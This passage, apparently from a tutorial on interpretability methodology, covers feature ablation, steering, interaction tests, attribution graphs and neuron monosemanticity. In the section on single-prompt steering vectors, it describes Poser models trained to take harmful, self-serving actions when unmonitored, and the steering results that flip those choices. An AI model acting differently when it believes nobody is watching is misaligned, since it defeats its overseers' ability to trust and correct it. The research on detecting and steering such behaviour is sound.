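The eye feature's advantage over random directions is 1.5 logits at both strength 2 and strength 5, so although strength 5 has the largest effect, the extra strength only adds damage. The researcher should choose strength 2. They should also report the whole curve, because a claim about normal use depends mainly on the row for strength 1.

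Fluency is hard to measure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard checks for very short answers and repeated words reported no problems in text that repeated whole phrases and had only a third of the normal variety of vocabulary. Measuring how probable the text is under the unsteered model does not help much, because the model assigns higher probability to repetitive text than to a genuine change of style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend comparing the variety of words with that in unsteered answers to the same prompts. Their threshold for acceptable text has not been calibrated against human readers, so it is worth reading a sample as well.

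The right prompts for testing specificity depend on the intervention. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so the useful prompts for ablation are those where the eye feature is active but the answer has nothing to do with eyes, such as "The eye clinic has 12 rooms and 5 are occupied, so the number of free rooms is". If ablation changes the answer there, the feature carries more than its label suggests. Steering acts on every prompt, so the researcher can test it with questions on any topic.

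A feature can activate very specifically and still have broad effects. In experiments with sentiment, subject and tense, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, yet steering a feature generally affected many. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how much steering changes other features, which it calls "collateral spread", and whether the effect keeps the same direction in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that earlier studies found steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts. The average effect could be 0.5 logits even if a quarter of the prompts moved the wrong way, so the researcher should also report how many moved in each direction.

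Stronger steering usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, which makes it hard to compare two features at different strengths. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares steering methods at settings that change the model's output by the same total amount. One common measure of that change is

$$D = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

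where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after steering. If the eye feature and a random direction both produce $D = 0.1$, but only the eye feature raises "ophthalmologist" by a logit, the difference can't be due to one of them having disturbed the model more.

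## How is a claim about a pair of features tested?

The claim about the ophthalmologist prompt concerns two features, so testing each one alone can't settle it. The claim that the eye and physician features carry the answer together could mean that the answer needs both, that either is enough, that their effects add up, or that one promotes the answer while the other opposes it. A researcher can usually tell which meaning fits by running each prompt four times.

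### The two-by-two test

The four runs ablate neither feature, only the eye feature, only the physician feature, and both. Call the resulting logit differences $m$, $m_E$, $m_P$ and $m_{EP}$. The drops are $D_E = m - m_E$, $D_P = m - m_P$ and $D_{EP} = m - m_{EP}$. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops:

$$I = D_{EP} - (D_E + D_P)$$

The table gives an invented example of each meaning, in logits.

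| Meaning | Drop without the eye feature | Drop without the physician feature | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| The effects add | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One promotes, the other opposes | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The joint drop is 2.0 in every row, so it can't distinguish the four meanings. It can also be small even when both features matter. If ablating one feature lowers the logit by 1.0 and ablating the other raises it by 0.9, ablating both lowers it by only 0.1, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters.

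A few MLP neurons could produce the first three patterns. Suppose each feature contributes 1 to a neuron's input when active, and call these contributions $e$ and $p$. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+p-1)$ responds only when both features are active. The expression $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-e-p)$ equals 1 when at least one is active, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+p)$ adds the two contributions.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for the same three patterns, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They studied connections between attention heads and MLPs, not SAE features. They sorted the connections by whether the output changed when they disrupted a connection in a normal run, when they restored it in a run on altered text, or both. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two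 AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND connections usually came from components with different functions. If SAE features behave similarly, a feature that really stands for eyes and one that really stands for physicians are unlikely to be interchangeable.

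The pattern of drops doesn't always identify the mechanism. If the eye feature is in an earlier layer and its only role is to activate the physician feature, ablating either one removes the whole effect, as it does when the answer needs both. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can check whether the physician feature's activation falls when they ablate the eye feature.

A positive interaction doesn't always indicate a backup either. In the earlier example, one feature adds 3 logits and triggers another that subtracts 1. Removing the first causes a drop of 2, removing the second a drop of −1, and removing both a drop of 2. The interaction is $2 - (2 - 1) = 1$, although neither feature can replace the other.

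### The eye and physician features on new prompts

To test both features at once, the comparison word must name someone who is not a physician and does not work with eyes, which rules out "oncologist" and "optician". "Engineer" meets both conditions and, like "ophthalmologist", follows "an". The table uses a new set of invented scores for "ophthalmologist" minus "engineer".

| Ablated | Logit difference on the showcase prompt | Drop on the showcase prompt | Mean drop on 40 held-out prompts |
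|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | | |
| Eye feature | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Physician feature | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

On the showcase prompt, the interaction is $2.1 - (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.5$. This is the difference between the physician feature's contribution when the eye feature is missing, $1.8 - 0.9 = 0.9$ logits, and its contribution when the eye feature is present, 0.4 logits. The features' effects seem to mostly add, with the physician feature partly making up for the loss of the eye feature.

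On the held-out prompts, the physician feature has no effect on average, whether or not the eye feature is present, so the claim about the pair fails. The eye feature's effect generalises, though it is smaller than on the showcase prompt.

Ablating the pair lowered the logit by 2.1 on the showcase prompt and by 0.5 on new prompts, but the eye feature accounts for all of the 0.5. Reporting only the joint drop would have hidden this, and readers who expect a selected effect to shrink would have taken the result as a success for the pair.

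Before rejecting the physician feature, the researcher should check how precisely the mean effect of zero was measured. If the effects on independent prompts have the same standard deviation as before, 0.6 logits, the 95% interval for a mean over 40 prompts extends about 0.2 logits on either side of zero. That rules out an average effect as large as the 0.4 logits on the showcase prompt. The researcher should also check whether positive and negative drops are cancelling out.

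The interaction of 0.5 on the showcase prompt was probably inflated. The joint drop equals the two single drops plus the interaction, so searching 1,770 pairs for the largest joint drop tends to select pairs whose interaction happens to be high on that prompt.

### Random partners and near-duplicates

Testing a claim about a pair takes more controls than testing a claim about a single feature. Ablating matched random pairs shows how much damage is caused by removing any two active features. Ablating each chosen feature with random partners shows whether its chosen partner matters. As in the controls for single features, the random partners have to be active at the same position with similar strength. The averages below are invented and continue the example.

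| Pair ablated | Drop on the showcase prompt | Mean drop on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Eye and physician | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Eye and a random feature | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Physician and a random feature | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Two random features | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On held-out prompts, the eye feature does just as well with a random partner as with its chosen one. The chosen pair also easily beats two random features, so a researcher who ran only that control would miss this and conclude that the pair was confirmed.

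Random controls also matter for larger sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes joint ablations of features selected for 12 combinations of task and SAE design. In one case, ablating nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of the same size and similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the set matters, but not that all nine features do, since two of them might account for the whole drop. Leaving out one feature at a time could help identify which ones matter, though it could miss features that can substitute for each other.

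The researcher also has to check that the two features are not near-duplicates. The "physician" feature might be another eye feature that activates only in clinical text. The two features' effects would then be additive in the two-by-two test, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model was combining two concepts.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two features as redundant when the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In standard ReLU SAEs, about 26% of the ten most dominant features belonged to such a pair. The encoders of redundant features often differed greatly, so two features can write similar directions into the model while activating in different contexts. For example, each might respond to colour in a different kind of sentence.

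Besides comparing directions, the researcher should therefore measure how often the two features are active together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) does this for image models by dividing the number of inputs on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. The paper treats a score above 0.5 as a sign of possible redundancy. The near misses from the paraphrase test also help, because a real physician feature should be active on the skin-doctor prompt, where the eye feature is inactive.

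### Logits, probabilities and loss

Whether two effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose each feature contributes 1.5 logits and the contributions add, so the interaction in logits is zero. If the model chooses between only two words, the probability of the right one is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the logit difference.

| Logit difference at the start | Drop in probability without one feature | Drop without both | Interaction in probability |
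|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.135 | 0.453 | +0.183 |
| 0.0 | 0.318 | 0.453 | −0.183 |

When effects are measured in probability, the same two features look like backups for each other on a prompt where the model is confident, but look as if the answer needs both on a prompt where it is undecided. Accuracy has a similar problem, because it doesn't change until the right answer falls behind another one. The logit difference is better for most purposes, but it isn't neutral either, because the later layers are not linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) proved in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that the interaction between features vanishes if everything from the ablated layer to the measured output is a linear function plus a constant. The researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results, and an interaction that changes sign between scales deserves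 little weight.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much more active they were in one language than in nine others. They then ablated the top two French features in Gemma 2 2B, separately and together. In some layers, ablating both increased the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the combined increase was roughly equal to that sum. They call the French features "synergistic".

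Backup features also produce a joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops, and part of the result may come from measuring the effect in loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token. In the two-word example, it is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, which rises slowly while the model is confident and faster as its confidence falls. Starting from $d = 3.0$, a drop of 1.5 logits raises the loss by 0.15, while a drop of 3.0 raises it by 0.64, more than twice the sum of two separate 0.15 increases. Small effects stay close to additive on any smooth scale, which could explain why Japanese, where the loss hardly changed, showed no interaction.

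Other papers use similar words for the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of gene activity in cells, uses "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum. An earlier companion study found this in all 20 feature pairs it tested, with a median ratio of 0.74. The word is natural if two features disrupt the same later features, which can be disrupted only once. But many people would also call two features redundant if each is sufficient, and then the joint effect is larger than the sum. Reporting all three drops avoids the confusion. Ma and colleagues' formula also has the opposite sign from the one here, because it measures what two features add when present instead of what the model loses without them.

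### Why interactions need more prompts

An interaction is harder to estimate than a single effect because it combines more measurements. The statistician Gelman explains the usual rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In a balanced experiment on two equal groups of people, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many people. An interaction as large as the average effect needs four times as many, and one twice as large needs no extra people.

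The factor is different for language models, because a researcher can run every prompt under all four conditions, whereas each person in Gelman's example receives only one treatment. The number of prompts needed depends on how much the interaction varies from prompt to prompt. If the three drops vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the interaction's standard deviation is $0.6\sqrt{3} \approx 1.04$ logits. In the earlier calculation, detecting an average effect of 0.5 logits took about nine independent prompts. Detecting an interaction of 0.25 logits takes about 107 by the same method, or 12 times as many.

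The number of held-out prompts needed may be much smaller, because a prompt with large single drops usually has a large joint drop too, and this shared variation cancels in the interaction. If the effects added exactly on every prompt, the interaction would not vary. The researcher can estimate the interaction's spread on the selection set and use it to choose the number of held-out prompts.

### How strongly do features interact in practice?

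The largest direct measurement comes from Ma and colleagues. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token and removed random subsets of them, keeping the rest of the activation fixed. They sampled 384 of the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible subsets. They used 256 to fit a model that adds up single-feature effects, and tested its predictions on the other 128. They then added a term to the model for each of the 120 pairs of features.

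They did this for six tasks, including subject–verb agreement and factual recall, in three language models. In the layers they mainly studied, summing the single effects left only about 1.5% to 8% of the variation unexplained on a typical prompt. Adding pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of task and model, and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996.

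This suggests that the effects of active features mostly add. But the unexplained share is a fraction of all the variation, so one or two strong features can make it small even if a particular weaker pair interacts strongly. The share also depends on the layer. On a name-copying task in Mistral-7B, it fell from 18% in layer 8 to 2% in layer 24, probably in part because fewer layers were left for effects to combine in. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, it rose from 20% to 26% between layers 8 and 27.

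Ma and colleagues also redescribed the same part of the activation using random directions instead of the learned features. The random directions interacted more in every comparison. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, they left 12% unexplained, against 2% for the learned features. SAE training therefore seems to find directions whose effects are unusually close to additive, although nothing in the training objective requires this.

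Interactions look much stronger in experiments that target known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something, as in the sentence about Ana and Ben. Ablating the three main heads reduced the model's margin of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. Ablating those three and their backups, 11 heads in total, reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the 11 individual effects (0.67). For random sets of 11 heads, the combined effect roughly equalled the sum of the individual effects. A two-by-two test on two of the main heads would have missed the backups, because it can detect interactions only between the heads it ablates.

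*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports ablations on the same kind of task, using GPT-2 features that each responded mainly to one name. Across ten features, ablating one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts whose answer was that feature's name, and did almost nothing on other prompts. Ablating 15 such features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, but this doesn't establish that the features back each other up. If each feature serves a different name, only one of the 15 matters much on any given prompt, so the joint ablation may lower the logit difference little more than a single ablation does. A drop too small to change the answer would also leave accuracy unchanged. Comparing the drop in logit difference after the joint ablation with the sum of the single drops, prompt by prompt, would show whether any backup exists.

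Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, raise a similar question. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search in Gemma 2 2B for groups of features that cause a translation into a particular language. Ablating the most active features changed the model's outputs so little that the search found causal groups for only seven words. Backups could explain this, as could the weak link between how active a feature is and how much it affects the output.

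*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies MLPs, where several features can contribute to the same neuron. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features span several layers. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the team kept the largest feature contribution at each neuron of one layer and deleted the rest. This preserved only 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. When they trained the crosscoder with a penalty on the smaller contributions, the figure rose to 63%. Without the penalty, most neurons evidently depend on several features at once. This does not show that any two of those features interact strongly in the final answer, because contributions to a neuron can simply add.

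### Steering with several features

In steering, the claim about a pair is usually that two features produce a behaviour better than one. An informal attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration tested this with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experimenters found 19 features on Neuronpedia whose strongest examples clearly referred to the tower. They steered with one feature from layer 15, then with two, then with eight from four middle layers, using an automated search to choose the strengths. A language model scored the answers on AxBench's three criteria.

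Steering with two or even eight features was only marginally better than steering with one well-chosen feature. The answers became slightly more fluent and followed instructions slightly better, but mentioned the tower a little less. The experimenters suggest that the features may be redundant, since the layer 15 and layer 19 features shared several of their strongest examples. Steering in layer 15 may also activate the features in later layers, which the experimenters could have checked by recording those activations. They also suggest that the search failed to find the best strengths, because the scores were very noisy and eight strengths are much harder to tune than one. The study covers one concept in one model, and it doesn't measure an interaction between features, because the strengths changed along with the number of features.

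*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar representations improves steering. The paper compares this approach with methods that select features for a task by statistical criteria. Those methods may leave more room for improvement than a hand-picked feature for a famous landmark.

A fair comparison also has to match the total strength. Two steering vectors of length 500 at right angles add up to a vector of length 707, so a pair may have a larger effect only because the combined vector is longer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed each pair from a group of three features at a strength of 500 per feature. Every pair ruined the model's explanation of how an engine works, but so did each feature alone at a strength of 1,000, so the damage didn't depend on combining features.

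Summing the effects of single features predicts their combined effect much less well in steering than in the ablation experiments. Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 16 features, each from a different layer, that an earlier study had published for improving answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The team tested 1,024 combinations at the published strengths on 1,400 questions, then fitted models to half the combinations and predicted accuracy for the rest. A model that summed single effects explained only about 36% of the variation in accuracy, and including interactions between pairs raised this to 61%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Some of the apparent interaction may come from measuring accuracy instead of logits. Even so, someone who combined the features with the best individual scores could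 easily have missed the best combination.

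## When is one example enough?

Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient with a cloudy lens to see an oncologist, and the developer wants to know why. The developer ablates the active features one at a time and finds that removing a feature for tumours changes the answer to "ophthalmologist". This result explains part of the mistake, even if the feature doesn't have the same effect on any other prompt.

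One example can also refute a general claim or prove that something is possible. A single sentence about a coffin showed that the Llama feature labelled "references to coffee" had the wrong label, and Templeton and colleagues showed that Claude could be steered into identifying itself as a bridge. In both cases, it doesn't matter how many prompts the researcher tried first, because a counterexample found after a thousand attempts still refutes the claim.

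A claim about other prompts needs more support than a single example. How much more depends on how well findings from one prompt generalise to others.

### What an attribution graph explains

An attribution graph gives a very detailed account of a single prompt, but it relies on a replacement model that uses features in place of the MLPs and only roughly matches the original model. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded the easiest prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident, and the prompts that the original model got wrong.

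A local version of the replacement model is built to explain a single prompt. It adds the replacement model's errors back in as constants and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt, so it reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly.

This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and diverges further away. Perturbing features in the original model gives better evidence. The results of these tests were broadly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

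An attribution graph made from one prompt may not apply to another, because the weight of an edge depends on the first feature's activation and the strength of its connection to the second feature, and both can change. The connection can run through attention, which the method holds fixed at the pattern from the original prompt. If a rewording makes the model attend to different words, the connection may weaken or disappear even though both features are still active.

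The graph also leaves out why the model attends to some words and not others. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, for example, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns. A feature missing from a graph may therefore still matter, even on that prompt.

To find mechanisms that hold across prompts, the researchers looked at the replacement model's weights, which are the same for every input. Interference between features often made these weights harder to interpret than the graphs, although the researchers did use them to explain how the model adds small numbers. They present the graphs for individual prompts as case studies.

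### Which parts of a graph keep their role?

Probe prompting, a method from 2025, uses varied prompts to examine the features in a graph. It starts with a graph for one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A language model lists the concepts involved, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person checks the list. Each concept then gets a short probe prompt, for example "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas".

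The method records which token in each probe activates a feature most strongly. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" goes into a group for Texas. A feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" goes into a group of features that promote "Austin".

In an informal test on Gemma 2 2B, about 64% of the features carried over when the prompt named a different city. The overlap was 80% to 92% in early layers and 0% to 50% in late ones. A feature that promotes "Austin" should become inactive when the city is Oakland, so a low overlap isn't necessarily a failure. To interpret the 64%, the researcher has to predict which features should change and which should stay the same, as in the paraphrase test with its near misses.

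The selected features only partly explained even their own prompts. Across five prompts, 70% of the input's influence on the answer passed through features in the pruned graph, and the rest passed through errors. The figure was 54% when only the selected features were counted. The test also involved no paraphrases, ablation or steering, so it can suggest that a feature still responds to Texas on another prompt, but not that the feature still contributes to the answer.

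### A steering vector trained on one prompt

Some researchers use one prompt to create a steering vector and then test it on many others. Dunefsky (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, did this without a dictionary of features. Training adjusts the vector $\mathbf{v}$ directly, to make a chosen continuation more or less probable:

$$\text{promotion: } \max_{\mathbf{v}} P_{\mathbf{v}}(y^{+}\mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{suppression: } \min_{\mathbf{v}} P_{\mathbf{v}}(y^{-}\mid x)$$

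Here $x$ is the training prompt, and $P_{\mathbf{v}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of continuation $y$ when the model runs with $\mathbf{v}$ added to its activations. A mixed version promotes one continuation and suppresses another.

The main test used Poser, a collection of role-play scenarios and models published by Clymer and colleagues in 2024. In each scenario, an AI agent chooses between a benign action and a harmful one that serves its own goals. Half of the 24 models always choose the benign action, while the other half choose the harmful one whenever the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. Dunefsky took one of these deceptive models and trained each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well. If a vector controls the choice, adding it should make benign choices harmful, and subtracting it should make harmful choices benign. The table gives the results for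 the best vector on the test prompts.

| Model's usual choice | Vector | Predicted result | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Added | Change to harmful | 93.4% |
| Harmful | Subtracted | Change to benign | 83.4% |
| Benign | Subtracted | No change | 1.1% |
| Harmful | Added | No change | 15.9% |

One prompt was enough here to find a direction that works on most others. The main exception is the last row, where adding the vector turned about one in six harmful choices into benign ones, the opposite of its usual effect.

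These figures describe the best vector, and the results varied with the training prompt, but the median of the longer vectors also performed well. A more serious limitation is that the test covered only one model, which Clymer and colleagues had trained to switch between two behaviours. Such training may create an unusually clear direction for the switch, and an ordinary model may not have an equally clear direction for naming eye doctors.

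In another experiment, vectors transferred perfectly but still didn't do what their creator wanted. If someone begins Gemma 2 2B's answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then describe him as a physicist. Vectors trained on one input removed "Just kidding!" and similar phrases from every answer, but the model still switched to the correct facts without warning. Someone who only counted the phrases would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer corrected itself. A vector built from contrasting examples had the same result, so training on a single input wasn't the cause.

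Dunefsky also found that some vectors trained on one prompt affected whether models refused requests in many other prompts, though this varied widely with the training prompt. Dunefsky suggests trying the vectors on a few validation prompts to find out which ones work. This is sensible, but the researcher is then using several prompts to choose the vector instead of one.

### Why training on one prompt can work

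The search for the best feature pair in a dictionary had 1,770 candidates, while a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers has infinitely many possible values. Some vector will almost certainly work on the training prompt, so success there is little evidence that it will work on others. It may still transfer, and a simple linear model shows why.

Suppose that a vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes the score of the chosen continuation on prompt $p$ by $\mathbf{g}_p\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where

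$$\mathbf{g}_p = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{r}_p$$

The part $\mathbf{g}$ is the same for every prompt. The part $\mathbf{r}_p$ is specific to the prompt, is at right angles to $\mathbf{g}$, and has the same length $\|\mathbf{r}\|$ each time. For a given length, the vector with the largest effect on prompt 1 points along $\mathbf{g}_1$. The ratio of its effect on a new prompt 2 to its effect on prompt 1 is

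$$\frac{\mathbf{g}_2\cdot\mathbf{g}_1}{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_1} = \frac{\|\mathbf{g}\|^2 + \mathbf{r}_1\cdot\mathbf{r}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}\|^2+\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

If the prompt-specific parts are unrelated, $\mathbf{r}_1\cdot\mathbf{r}_2$ is zero on average, and the ratio has the same form as the shrinkage formula. With $\|\mathbf{g}\|^2 = 0.1$ and $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = 0.9$, a tenth of the effect carries over, as it did for the best feature pair.

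However, the trained vector's effect can be much more consistent than the best feature pair's. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so $\mathbf{r}_1\cdot\mathbf{r}_2$ is nearly always close to zero. The ratio then has a standard deviation of only 0.018 around its average of 0.1. The effect on new prompts is small but almost always in the right direction, and the researcher can increase it by making the vector longer. The best feature pair had the same average ratio, but its effect had the wrong sign on more than a third of new prompts. The researcher had to choose it from a fixed list, which might not contain any pair that pointed close to $\mathbf{g}_1$.

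In practice, the prompt-specific parts are probably less random than this. If they vary in only 25 directions, perhaps because the prompts share a few formats and topics, the standard deviation rises to 0.18, and the effect has the wrong sign on nearly 30% of new prompts. The linear model is also only roughly accurate for vectors long enough to change an answer.

A dictionary's features come with labels, which researchers can test and compare, but Dunefsky points out that the dictionary may not contain the direction they need. A trained vector shows that some direction produces the behaviour, but not what that direction represents.

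### How reliable are steering vectors?

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effects of steering vectors varied widely between prompts and were the opposite of those intended on some inputs. In Poser, Clymer and colleagues built a vector from a contrasting dataset based only on prompts where the models behaved well. Adding the vector led deceptive models to choose the harmful action, but so did subtracting it. The vector trained on one prompt did better under the same restriction, so a larger dataset does not guarantee a better vector.

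Since then, researchers have found more ways to make vectors that work, but they still have to test each one. Dunefsky describes MELBO, a method that trains vectors on one prompt without specifying the behaviour they should produce. In one case, its developers searched through 32 vectors to find two with the effect they wanted. Dunefsky also discusses a report by Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind, which tested optimised vectors, including some trained on a single example, on a version of Gemini 1.5. The vectors did not beat prompting on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. Dunefsky replies that steering is most useful where prompting can't be trusted, for example with a deceptive model.

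Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took steering vectors directly from a model's neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. They chose neurons by what activated each one and what it contributed to the output, and found that the vectors steered about as well as trained methods. SAE features chosen by label did worse than this in AxBench. The result also raises the possibility that neurons are clear enough for a researcher to learn a lot from a few examples.

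### The claim that most neurons have one job

If a neuron or feature does the same thing wherever it is active, one prompt can reveal much about what it does. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons in modern language models are like this. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label GPT-2 XL's neurons. Only about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

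The new figures come from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. An estimated 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a Titanic neuron activates strongly on text about the ship, while its weaker activations include text about other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

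The projects that reported 1.7% and 90% used different methods as well as different models, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much clearer models have become. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% of them have one main meaning. Much of the increase therefore comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts as interpretable.

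That standard is the main point of dispute. Cammarata's essay argues that neurons often begin with one pattern and branch out into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this counts as one job, a neuron that began with "oph" and later extended to eye diseases might count as one too, though it would still be wrong to say that it simply represents eyes.

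Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries about combinations, because understanding two neurons separately does not reveal everything they might do together. The same problem applies to the eye and physician features. Even if 90% of units had one job and their jobs were independent, only 81% of random pairs would consist of two such units.

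### Tests of the neurons

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped the situations in which a neuron affects later parts of the model into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The team also accepts that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, so a researcher who found it through a tornado prompt would describe it badly.

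AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text, which is an easy test. In a harder test, the team ablated neurons and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed.

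Strong activations matter most in this model. On each token, the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the MLPs they studied and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The descriptions were also most accurate for strong activations. If a neuron is only weakly active on the showcase prompt, an accurate description of its main function may explain little of what it does there.

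inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't test whether each neuron has one job, and the critique leaves that question to a later study. But it does suggest that a single neuron is usually a small part of the computation, even if its job is clear.

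### A clear job without the claimed effect

A neuron can appear to do different things depending on whether a researcher examines what activates it or what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" on two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone who read only that description would not expect this effect.

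They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, which supports the view that neurons are fairly clear. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons were related to the fact. An eye neuron could therefore respond only to eyes, add only information about eyes, and still make little difference to whether the model answers "ophthalmologist", because other neurons may supply enough of the same information.

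A high share of neurons with one job also doesn't guarantee the same share among neurons that researchers select. Suppose 90% of neurons have one job, and that a neuron with several is five times as likely to do something striking on a given prompt. Among the neurons chosen for a striking result, the share with several jobs would be

$$\frac{0.1\times 5}{0.1\times 5 + 0.9\times 1} \approx 36\%$$

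The factor of five is invented, but some difference of this kind is likely, because an unexpected second function would make a neuron stand out.
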